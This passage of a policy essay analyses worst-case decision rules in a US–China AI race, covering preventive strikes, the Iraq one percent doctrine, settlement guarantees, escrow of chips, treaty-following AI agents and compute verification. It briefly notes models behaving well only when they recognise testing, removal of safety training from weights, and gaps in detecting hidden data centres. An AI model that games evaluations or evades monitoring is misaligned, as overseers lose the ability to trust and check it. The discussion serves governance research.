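An AI race can have the same structure, with loss of control as the worse disaster. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example made the choice that Kavka's principle recommends when it accepted a 10 percent chance of losing control to avoid a 20 percent chance of Chinese dominance. The assumption that one disaster is as bad as the other is hardest to accept in this case, and McMahan's argument about future generations applies fully.

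### Three meanings of "robustly better"

People often call an option "robust" when they recommend it under uncertainty. This can mean that its worst case is better than the alternative's, or that it is better under every credible probability. A strike with a loss of 30 is robust in the first sense but not the second, because it is better than waiting only if the chance of a breach is above 30 percent, and most of the credible range is below that.

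Ben-Haim's criterion uses "robust" in a third sense, to mean able to tolerate error and still deliver an acceptable result. If the follower can bear an expected loss of 35, attacking is always acceptable, while waiting is unacceptable if the chance of a breach is above 35 percent. If it can bear a loss of only 25, attacking is never acceptable, and waiting is acceptable if the chance of a breach is at most 25 percent.

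The table also covers the case where the cost of an attack is unknown but falls within the earlier range of 30 to 120. The best estimates are the midpoints of the ranges.

| Meaning of "robustly better" | Attack known to cost 30 | Attack costs 30 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the better worst case | Attack | Wait |
| Is better under every credible probability | Neither | Neither |
| Tolerates more error while keeping the expected loss to 35 | Attack | Wait |
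| Tolerates more error while keeping the expected loss to 25 | Wait | Wait |

Someone who calls an attack "robustly better" may have shown only that it has a better worst case than waiting when the harm it would do is known. But defenders of waiting can't claim that it is better under every credible probability, because an attack would do better if a breach were very likely and a general war very unlikely.

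The right standard for starting a war seems to be that attacking is better than not attacking under every credible probability of a breach, because the attacker imposes large and permanent losses on people who may have done nothing wrong. With a known cost of 30, an attack would meet this standard only if the lowest credible probability of a breach were above 30 percent. The follower would need evidence that a breach is likely, whereas the maxmin rule lets it attack because nobody has shown that a breach is unlikely.

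This standard often doesn't determine which option to choose. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that when this happens, people keep doing what they are already doing unless an alternative is better under every probability they take seriously. A follower at peace would then stay at peace, but one already racing would keep racing and might refuse a good settlement merely because it couldn't prove that settling was better.

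A promised share can make the meanings agree. If the share is worth 20, as in the earlier example, the settlement is worth between −28 and 14 across the credible range of probabilities, while an attack is worth −30. Settling is then better under every credible probability, including the worst case, and it would meet any requirement that the attack could meet.

In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) apply Ben-Haim's approach to dividing a defence budget when the likelihood and outcome of a war are extremely uncertain. They conclude that aiming for an adequate result that survives large errors will usually be preferable. However, a government can adjust its budget every year, unlike a strike, which it can't take back.

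### The price of removing a worst case

Sunstein thinks strong precautions against a possible catastrophe can be reasonable, including in AI, and he would accept taking too many of them. But he opposes eliminating the worst case regardless of the consequences. He says this causes serious trouble when the precaution imposes high costs and risks of its own, removes large benefits, or creates new risks that nobody can quantify. A preventive strike on a leader that had offered a settlement would probably do all three.

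He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser gives up by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing probabilities. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Under the worst-outcome rule, the chooser takes the first. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but rather foolish if the difference is too small to notice.

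He also asks what would happen to a society that tried to remove each of many possible catastrophes. It might spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for dangers that were less terrible but 90 percent likely. The maxmin rule can cause a similar problem when a government applies it to one danger at a time. Suppose a follower faces three unrelated dangers. Each has a credible chance of up to 40 percent of ruining it, which would be a loss of 100, and the follower can remove each by spending 30. Taken separately, each danger has a worst expected loss of 40, so the follower removes all three and loses 90. But it can be ruined only once. If it left all three alone, its worst chance of ruin would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, and its expected loss would be 78, which is less than the 90 it loses by removing them.

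The way worst-case rules were used in the past is another reason to be careful with them. Sunstein notes that their defenders applied them to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. In both examples, avoiding the worst case meant giving up benefits that the defenders hadn't properly counted.

He also cites experiments in which people chose how to distribute income in a society. Most preferred the highest average income that kept everybody above a decent minimum to either the highest possible average or the best possible position for the worst-off. A follower that reasoned the same way would insist on a tolerable minimum and, once that was secured, rely on its best estimates.

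### The one percent doctrine and the war in Iraq

A famous example of worst-case reasoning takes its name from the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind relied on interviews, and there is no public transcript of the meeting where Cheney said this.

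The remark goes much further than the maxmin rule. Under that rule, a government that took 1 percent as the top of its range would multiply the loss from subordination by 0.01. That loss would have to exceed 3,000, thirty times the figure used in the examples here, to justify a conflict with a loss of 30. If the government treats 1 percent as certainty, any loss from subordination above 30 is enough.

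The public record on Iraq is less clear. The White House's National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that a greater threat made inaction riskier and strengthened the case for acting early, even if nobody knew when or where an enemy would attack. In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, President George W. Bush said that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud. Both statements resemble worst-case reasoning. But in August Cheney had told veterans that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and someone who has no doubt doesn't need a special rule for unknown probabilities. We can't tell from these statements how much the decision was driven by fear of a small chance and how much by officials' certainty.

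They paid less attention to how badly the war might go. On the day of Bush's speech, the CIA director, George Tenet, sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a letter with a declassified assessment. The agency judged that Iraq was, for now, stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but that Saddam would probably become much less constrained if he decided an American attack was unavoidable. An invasion could therefore make the feared attack more likely. In January 2003, American intelligence analysts also warned that rival groups in Iraq might fight one another after Saddam fell. Two months later, days before the invasion, Cheney said on television that he expected Iraqis to greet American troops as liberators.

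Applying the maxmin rule consistently would have meant comparing the worst credible result of leaving Saddam in power with the worst credible result of invading. In his public statements, Cheney instead compared an alarming view of inaction with a hopeful view of war, which would make almost any preventive war look attractive.

American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By the time American troops withdrew in December 2011, nearly 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died. A bad result doesn't prove that a decision was unreasonable, and many foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. But warnings about the war were available beforehand, and the people deciding whether to invade should have weighed them.

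Supporters of preventive war often point to March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and France and Britain didn't drive them out. In *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that this choice was more reasonable than it now appears. French and British leaders worried that force might succeed for a while but leave Germany more hostile and determined to rearm. An attack can weaken a rival and still make the long-term danger worse, which Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox.

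Nobody can know what would have happened in 1936, but given what Hitler did later, many people will think the gamble worth taking. In Iraq the United States avoided a vengeful Saddam by overthrowing him, but then had to occupy the country. A follower that bombed a stronger leader's data centres couldn't overthrow the leader's government, and would have to live with whatever government emerged from the attack.

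## How to give a settlement a better worst case

A follower that judges its options by their worst case has less reason to race or attack if the leader makes settling less dangerous. The leader can lower the highest credible probability of a breach, q_hi, or raise the floor that the follower keeps after a breach, and either helps much more than promising a larger share.

### How large a floor the follower needs

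In the race at even odds, q_hi was 60 percent, and a breach left the follower with 1 unit. Suppose instead that the follower would keep f units whatever the leader did. The worst-case value of settling is then

0.4 × ln 5,000 + 0.6 × ln f = 3.41 + 0.6 × ln f

The race is worth 4.61 to the follower, so it prefers to settle once f is above about 7.4 units. The follower starts with 10 units, so the leader wouldn't have to hand over anything extra if the follower could be sure of keeping three-quarters of that.

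| Highest credible breach probability | Secure units needed | Share of the promised 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.04% |
| 60% | 7.4 | 0.15% |
| 70% | 19 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 38 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 65 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 100 | 2% |

Even under complete ignorance, which the last row covers, the follower would be as well off settling as racing if it were sure of 2 percent of its promised share. But the two powers own only 20 units between them when they sign, so they can't set aside the 100 units this would take. If the leader handed over everything it had, the follower's floor would be 20 units, which is enough only while q_hi is below about 71 percent. A higher floor would have to come from wealth created after they sign.

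Small floors have such a large effect here because the utility function is logarithmic. With the square-root function, the follower would need about 1,370 secure units at a q_hi of 60 percent, and about 2,550 under complete ignorance. A state that mainly wants a large share therefore needs a much larger floor than one that mainly fears ruin.

The floor also has to survive the breach. If it has only an even chance of surviving, and the follower otherwise ends up with 1 unit, the floor must be about 54 units instead of 7.4. A leader that can't provide that much can combine a smaller floor with other reassurance that lowers q_hi. With 3 secure units, for example, the follower settles once q_hi falls to about 52 percent.

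### Payment in advance

The simplest way to improve the worst case is to hand over part of the promised share before anyone becomes dominant. Knowledge, trained engineers and many small power plants suit this better than money in a bank, which a dominant leader could seize more easily. After the McMahon Act, for example, Britain still had what its scientists had learned in the Manhattan Project.

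*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) explains why payments alone often fail to stop a race. A follower that receives a lump sum can keep the money and go on racing. If the payments are yearly, a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs to buy off its rival. The follower can foresee this, so it won't agree to yearly payments.

Under their alternative, the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous research. The follower then stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that this can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the gap between the two must be neither too small nor too large. They compare the arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries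 with civilian nuclear energy and those countries give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and nine have done so.

Sharing reduces the leader's lead, and the follower may use the technology militarily. Critics of the nuclear bargain make a similar complaint about civilian assistance. The arrangement also stops working once the leader is so far ahead that the follower couldn't usefully race again, although the follower keeps whatever it has learned.

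Computers in the follower's own country can also improve its worst case, unless the leader can switch them off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches for chips. These switches could stop a forbidden training run, but if the leader controlled them, it could also shut down the computers the follower relies on. A settlement would therefore have to specify who controls the switches.

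### Forces that keep a breach dangerous

A follower with nuclear weapons can insist on keeping them usable. Forethought cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. A settlement over AI might similarly restrict missile defences and systems for tracking submarines.

This mainly stops the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, rather than helping the follower survive one. In the earlier example, the chance that nobody could stop the leader was at most 80 percent, and the chance that it would then want to break its promise was at most 50 percent. If secure submarines lowered the first figure to 50 percent, q_hi would fall from 40 to 25 percent, which is low enough for the follower in the attack example to wait.

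This also leaves the leader vulnerable to everyone else. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection against smaller hostile states. A leader that expected AI to make good defences possible would be tempted to leave a settlement for the same reason, and its voters might find it hard to understand why they should stay exposed to a missile attack.

### Why money already spent proves nothing

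Most other devices try to lower q_hi by giving the leader a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest classify the costs that a leader might accept for this purpose:

| Kind of cost | When the leader bears it | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No |
| Instalment cost | Later | No |
| Tied hands, such as a public pledge | Later | Yes |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now | Yes |

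The model of restrained and aggressive leaders shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose a preventive conflict would cost the leader 30 (the figures here are invented). An aggressive leader would gain 200 from exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose also that the follower will hold back only if the leader first spends some amount m.

1. A restrained leader loses m if it pays and 30 if it refuses, so it will pay anything up to 30.
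2. An aggressive leader that pays can exploit its advantage later and end up with 200 − m. If it refuses, it loses 30. It will therefore pay anything up to 230.
3. Any sum that a restrained leader would pay, an aggressive one would pay too. The follower learns nothing from the payment.

Instalment costs fail in the same way, because the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its promise. Spending can still help indirectly, for instance if voters would be angrier about a broken promise that had already cost them a lot.

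Now suppose that the leader loses m only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader gets 200 − m by breaking it and zero by keeping it. If the penalty is 150, it breaks the promise and comes out 50 ahead. If the penalty is 200 or more, it has nothing to gain. Both kinds of leader would accept a penalty that large, since both want to avoid a conflict and neither expects to incur it. The follower still can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to, because neither kind would gain by breaking the promise. A deposit that the leader forfeits if it breaks the promise would also have to be at least 200.

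This result assumes that someone will certainly collect the penalty. If the chance is only 50 percent, the penalty has to be 400. It also assumes that the follower knows how much an aggressive leader would gain. A cautious follower would use the highest estimate it takes seriously. That estimate should cover future governments as well as the present one, because a change of aims undermines the penalty only if the new government would gain more than it would lose.

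Patell and Guest find an exception in which the two kinds of leader behave differently. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. It would then refuse a large enough penalty (at least 230 in the example), which would reveal its intentions. Even then, sunk costs don't distinguish the two kinds of leader.

A smaller penalty can still help, because some aggressive leaders have less to gain than others. Suppose the follower thinks there is at most a 60 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, and is confident that a penalty of 150 would deter at least a quarter of aggressive leaders. Then q_hi falls to 45 percent, just low enough for the follower in the race example to settle.

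### Deposits and chips abroad

In an *escrow* arrangement, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. But a deposit made by a leader in AI matters less as the leader grows. In Forethought's example, the leader ends up with 5,000 units if it keeps its word and 10,000 if it takes everything. To remove the gain from breaking the promise, the deposit would have to be worth 5,000 units at the time of the breach. The leader owns only 10 units when it signs, so even depositing everything would provide just one five-hundredth of the amount needed.

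Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. No museum's collection seems likely to restrain a government that could dominate the world. A growing deposit is more promising, but the leader has to keep adding to it and could stop once it no longer feared the consequences.

If the leader gets its deposit back after ten years, it can wait until then and break its promise without losing the deposit. The delay may still be valuable to a follower that could use the time to catch up or negotiate better terms.

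Using chips as collateral might avoid the need for a repayment date. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The agreement would have to specify the share of the leader's computing power kept abroad rather than a number of chips, because a leader with 40 percent of its computing power abroad would have only 25 percent there after doubling its capacity at home.

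A dominant leader might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the follower, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive advantage. The host would become a military target, and it might also copy the leader's models or threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute.

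American policy is moving towards tighter control over who can use such chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes new rules meant to stop China from getting American technology through overseas data centres. The rules don't rule out depositing chips in a neutral country, but a government that worries about who can rent its chips is unlikely to let somebody else hold them hostage. The parties would also need to know that the chips were still there. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, treats large-scale smuggling as an existing problem and assesses ways to verify where chips are.

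### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gains a decisive advantage. If one grows too fast or grabs more than its share, the other retaliates. Each power would then have many chances to gain a little by cheating instead of one chance to gain a lot. In the earlier table, a leader with a clear lead valued all future cooperation at 450 units and broke its promise because it could gain 500 at once. If the follower could respond before the leader gained more than 100, the leader would do better to keep its promise each time.

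Forethought gives three conditions for this to work: each side must be able to see the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. An intelligence explosion threatens all three, because progress can be hidden, a few months' lead might be decisive, and a leader that expects to win everything soon has little reason to be patient. The steps would have to be short relative to the pace of AI progress, which might mean reviewing the balance every month.

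A record of honesty in the early rounds would be weak evidence about later rounds. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about promises between AI systems, argues that when the stakes keep rising, most parties will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. This also applies to states. A commenter replied that the parties could use the early rounds to arrange for many small decisions instead of a few large ones. That is roughly the purpose of balanced growth, so the objection to relying on early honesty is strongest if the arrangement has a foreseeable end.

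The two powers could also renegotiate in stages. A first agreement might cover only resources that either could use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whichever power is stronger at a review can demand better terms, so both may race to become the stronger one as the date approaches.

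Balanced growth requires the leader to give up its lead, or at least the chance to extend it. It also slows both powers, so a third might overtake them. A sudden but innocent breakthrough could look like cheating and provoke retaliation. The arrangement prevents a decisive advantage, but it does not help a follower that discovers one too late.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A government that wants to break a promise needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse or tell the press. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) points out that obedient AI agents would remove this obstacle. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with such agents could break a promise more easily, even with the same aims.

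The proposed remedy is to build agents that follow instructions except when that would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for clauses its task might breach and weigh the plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it might consult other law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the action was to violate the treaty, and refuse if the likelihood was above the level the treaty allowed.

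Maas and Olasunkanmi mention the fear that a leader will break its promises to share AI's benefits, and they think treaty-following agents could make such promises nearly irrevocable. But agents' refusal to violate a treaty seems better suited to preventing expropriation and subordination, which take a great deal of work, than to making anyone pay. A government that wanted to keep the money could just not ask its agents to send it, unless the treaty also put them in charge of the payments.

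The technology isn't ready. In 2025, judges at a leading international law competition for students gave AI-written submissions average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. In other experiments, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but didn't apply that method. Models may also behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested. More capable systems will probably reason better about law, but that doesn't guarantee that they will obey it.

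Even a perfect treaty-following agent would help only if the leader couldn't replace it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the usual safety training. The leader could also train a successor without the restriction. One answer is to make each system refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. That would be very difficult. It could also be dangerous, because it could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones, and people may need to change an AI system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

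*Active shields* apply a similar idea to weapons. They would fire only in response to an attack, so their owner couldn't use them to start a war. They would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal. They would also have to identify attacks reliably, since their operator might fake one to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that shuts down inside a foreign country's borders is simpler, since it only has to detect its location.

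### Joint enforcers and automatic penalties

The United States and China could build an enforcer stronger than either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military force run by AI systems that both countries had designed and could inspect. Of all these devices, this one is arguably the most likely to keep working if one country pulls ahead, because that country would still be weaker than the enforcer.

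The outcome then depends on who controls the enforcer. Forethought acknowledges that capturing such a force would be the most valuable prize in the world, but hopes that AI systems could be harder to corrupt than human commanders. The follower would exchange the risk of a breach for the risk that someone captures the enforcer or that it malfunctions. If either event would leave the follower in the race example with 1 unit, it should accept only if it can rule out a more than 46 percent chance of capture or malfunction. The leader would take the same risk and also give up its supremacy, so it might agree only while it was still unsure of coming first.

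An arbitrator that only checked the parties' intentions would be less threatening. But to judge AI systems reliably, it might have to be far more capable than they are and keep growing as they do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that this could take more resources than the cooperation is worth.

The two countries could instead merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, currencies. Forethought also mentions a proposal for the great powers to develop frontier AI jointly. There would then be no single leader to break a promise, though each country would worry that the other might copy the results and leave.

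An automatic penalty can be enforced without an army. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut power to the leader's main military data centres if sensors detected an unprovoked attack. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in September 2025, although Russia and China rejected the move. The deal had imposed no comparable penalty on the United States when it withdrew. A settlement over AI would have to penalise the stronger party, which is also best able to refuse the penalty.

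A penalty large enough to deter a breach would also be a disaster if triggered by mistake. If the sensors had a 1 percent chance each year of reporting an attack that hadn't happened, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 years would be about 40 percent. Unusual weather has contributed to false nuclear alarms. The follower might even stage an attack on itself to trigger the penalty and cripple the leader, and each side would have a reason to favour triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. A way to cancel the penalty would reduce these dangers, but a dominant leader might use it to escape the penalty.

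Forethought suggests giving AI systems the authority to retaliate in proportion to a violation, which would be less crude than an all-or-nothing device. But a leader that could bind itself to keep a promise could probably also bind itself to carry out a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave no way to back out when the stakes are high.

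### What inspectors can check

Balanced growth, chips abroad and treaty-following agents all depend on *verification*, each side's ability to check what the other is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) presents one scheme as workable. Countries would install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in their data centres and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could examine secret information without revealing it. Rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to check.

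Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think watching known chips is feasible, because inspectors could cut the power if all else failed. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, since only a few companies can make them. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think other methods could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

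How easily a satellite could spot a hidden site depends on its size, which they measure in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Size of site | Power use | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

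In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. A state might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 H100 chips, though Koopmanschap and Barten think that would be difficult.

Such a site would hold roughly half a percent of the world's advanced AI chips. If that were enough to build superintelligence, the site would be a serious failure for a treaty banning it. The site matters less under a settlement that lets both sides keep developing AI, because a small secret site adds little to a large open programme. But as methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so the largest hidden site that a follower can safely ignore shrinks.

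Checking what known chips are doing is also partly unsolved. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide it. Counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034.

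Researchers are working on methods that don't depend on trusting the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 to see whether the chip was doing what its operator had declared. This work is still far from being able to monitor a hostile state's data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) cautions that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states, and that AI capabilities are still outpacing the ability to test them.

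The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses these gaps by requiring countries to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors can't verify. This would work with present technology, but it would be a large sacrifice for a leader that wanted AI's benefits soon.

Verification is also less useful for a promise to share than for a promise not to build something. Inspectors can count chips and search for secret projects, but they can't observe whether a future government will want to share. Inspections are most useful while the follower can still respond to a breach, which it can't do once the leader is dominant.

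Interest in the subject is growing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work.
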